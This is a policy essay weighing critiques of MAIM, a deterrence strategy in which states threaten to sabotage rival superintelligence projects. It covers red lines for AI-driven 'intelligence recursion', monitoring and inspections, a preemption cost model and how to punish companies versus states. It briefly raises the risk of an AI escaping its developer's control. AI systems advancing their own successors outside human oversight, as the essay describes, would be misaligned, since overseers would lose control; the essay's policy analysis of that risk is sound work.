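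The clearest red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis (2025) objects that such lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat.

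This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about monitoring. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a laboratory might hand over its research to AI systems gradually, with no outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will eventually show when a laboratory has crossed the line, so their proposal depends on the same access that a treaty would.

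Abecassis also worries that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest it would take months to years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since their AI is only months apart. If they are right, the threat of sabotage may be unnecessary as well as dangerous.

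Enforcement is also harder when projects are hidden or scattered. Arnold argues, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that governments may not see enough of each other's progress to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that hardening them would take money and time away from research. This is true of the largest sites in 2025, but less so of a training run divided among 20 smaller ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

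### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it stops the work itself or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. Iklé had the same doubt about responses that only restore the previous situation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much this matters. It begins with a nuclear first strike that costs I to attempt, succeeds with probability π and brings damage D from retaliation if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

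[I + (1 − π)D]/π.

If I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.5, the prize must exceed 102. If the chance of success, π, falls to 0.1, the prize must exceed 910. But if failure brings no retaliation (D = 0), the same fall in π raises the threshold only from 2 to 10. Sabotage that merely makes success less likely is therefore a much weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation.

The paper's own model of an AI race is bleaker. It assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot retaliate. Staying out of the race offers no safety, because if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser suffers the same catastrophe. If the victory were less complete, the loser might still be able to punish the winner, and the conclusion would be weaker.

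Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. They describe it as preemption, comparable to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say it can be useful even if a rival keeps racing, because sabotage slows the rival's project and shows how seriously others take it. This defence is plausible, but it changes the proposal, because governments would have to keep carrying out attacks, not just threaten them. The comparison with Iran also looks weaker now, since a second war began five months after they published it.

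The RAND researchers call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a government might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying to dominate the world with superintelligence is the coercive act, and that the temptation to attack exists whether or not anyone names it. They are right about the temptation, but governments that prepare for sabotage will place more malware in each other's data centres, and a victim may not be able to tell whether it is meant to stop one project or to start a war.

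*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It discusses earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. If this is correct, reliable inspection would do much to sustain restraint, and punishment would matter less. The paper's model also allows for a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. A government that expected a safe loss would have less reason to attack.

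The AI Frontiers proposal includes sabotage as a fallback in case either country refused or ended the whole-lab inspections Hendrycks had suggested. It is better to tie the threat to the refusal of an agreed inspection than to a rumour about a laboratory's progress, because the refusal is a much clearer signal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, still cites supporters and critics of MAIM as holding "different views".

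### Punishing a company and confronting a state

Most of these difficulties arise because no higher authority has power over a state that violates the limits. A company's government can fine it, withdraw its licence, seize its chips or prosecute its managers without risking a war. The draft treaty would require every member to punish people and organisations that do forbidden research.

A government can also correct a company's violation without admitting guilt. If American inspectors found a secret training run at a private Chinese company, Beijing could blame the managers, close the site and remain in the agreement. If the run belonged to the Chinese state, the leaders who ordered it would have to confess or deny it. The Soviet Union admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation only under Gorbachev, who had not started the project.

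This advantage disappears if the government is secretly behind the company. Any fines would then be for show, and a treaty should hold the state responsible either way. Even an honest government may hesitate to punish its best AI company, especially if the government owns shares in the company or depends on it for defence.

State ownership would also make sabotage more dangerous. When North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, President Obama called it vandalism rather than an act of war, and the United States responded with sanctions. It would probably have reacted more strongly to an attack on a weapons laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would alarm China and give it an obvious target.

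A rival could at least speak directly to the government that controlled the project. This would help if the violation came from overconfident officials whose leader had not understood the risk. If the leader had ordered it, the rival would have to offer him something he wanted more than the model or threaten him with something he feared more than losing the race.
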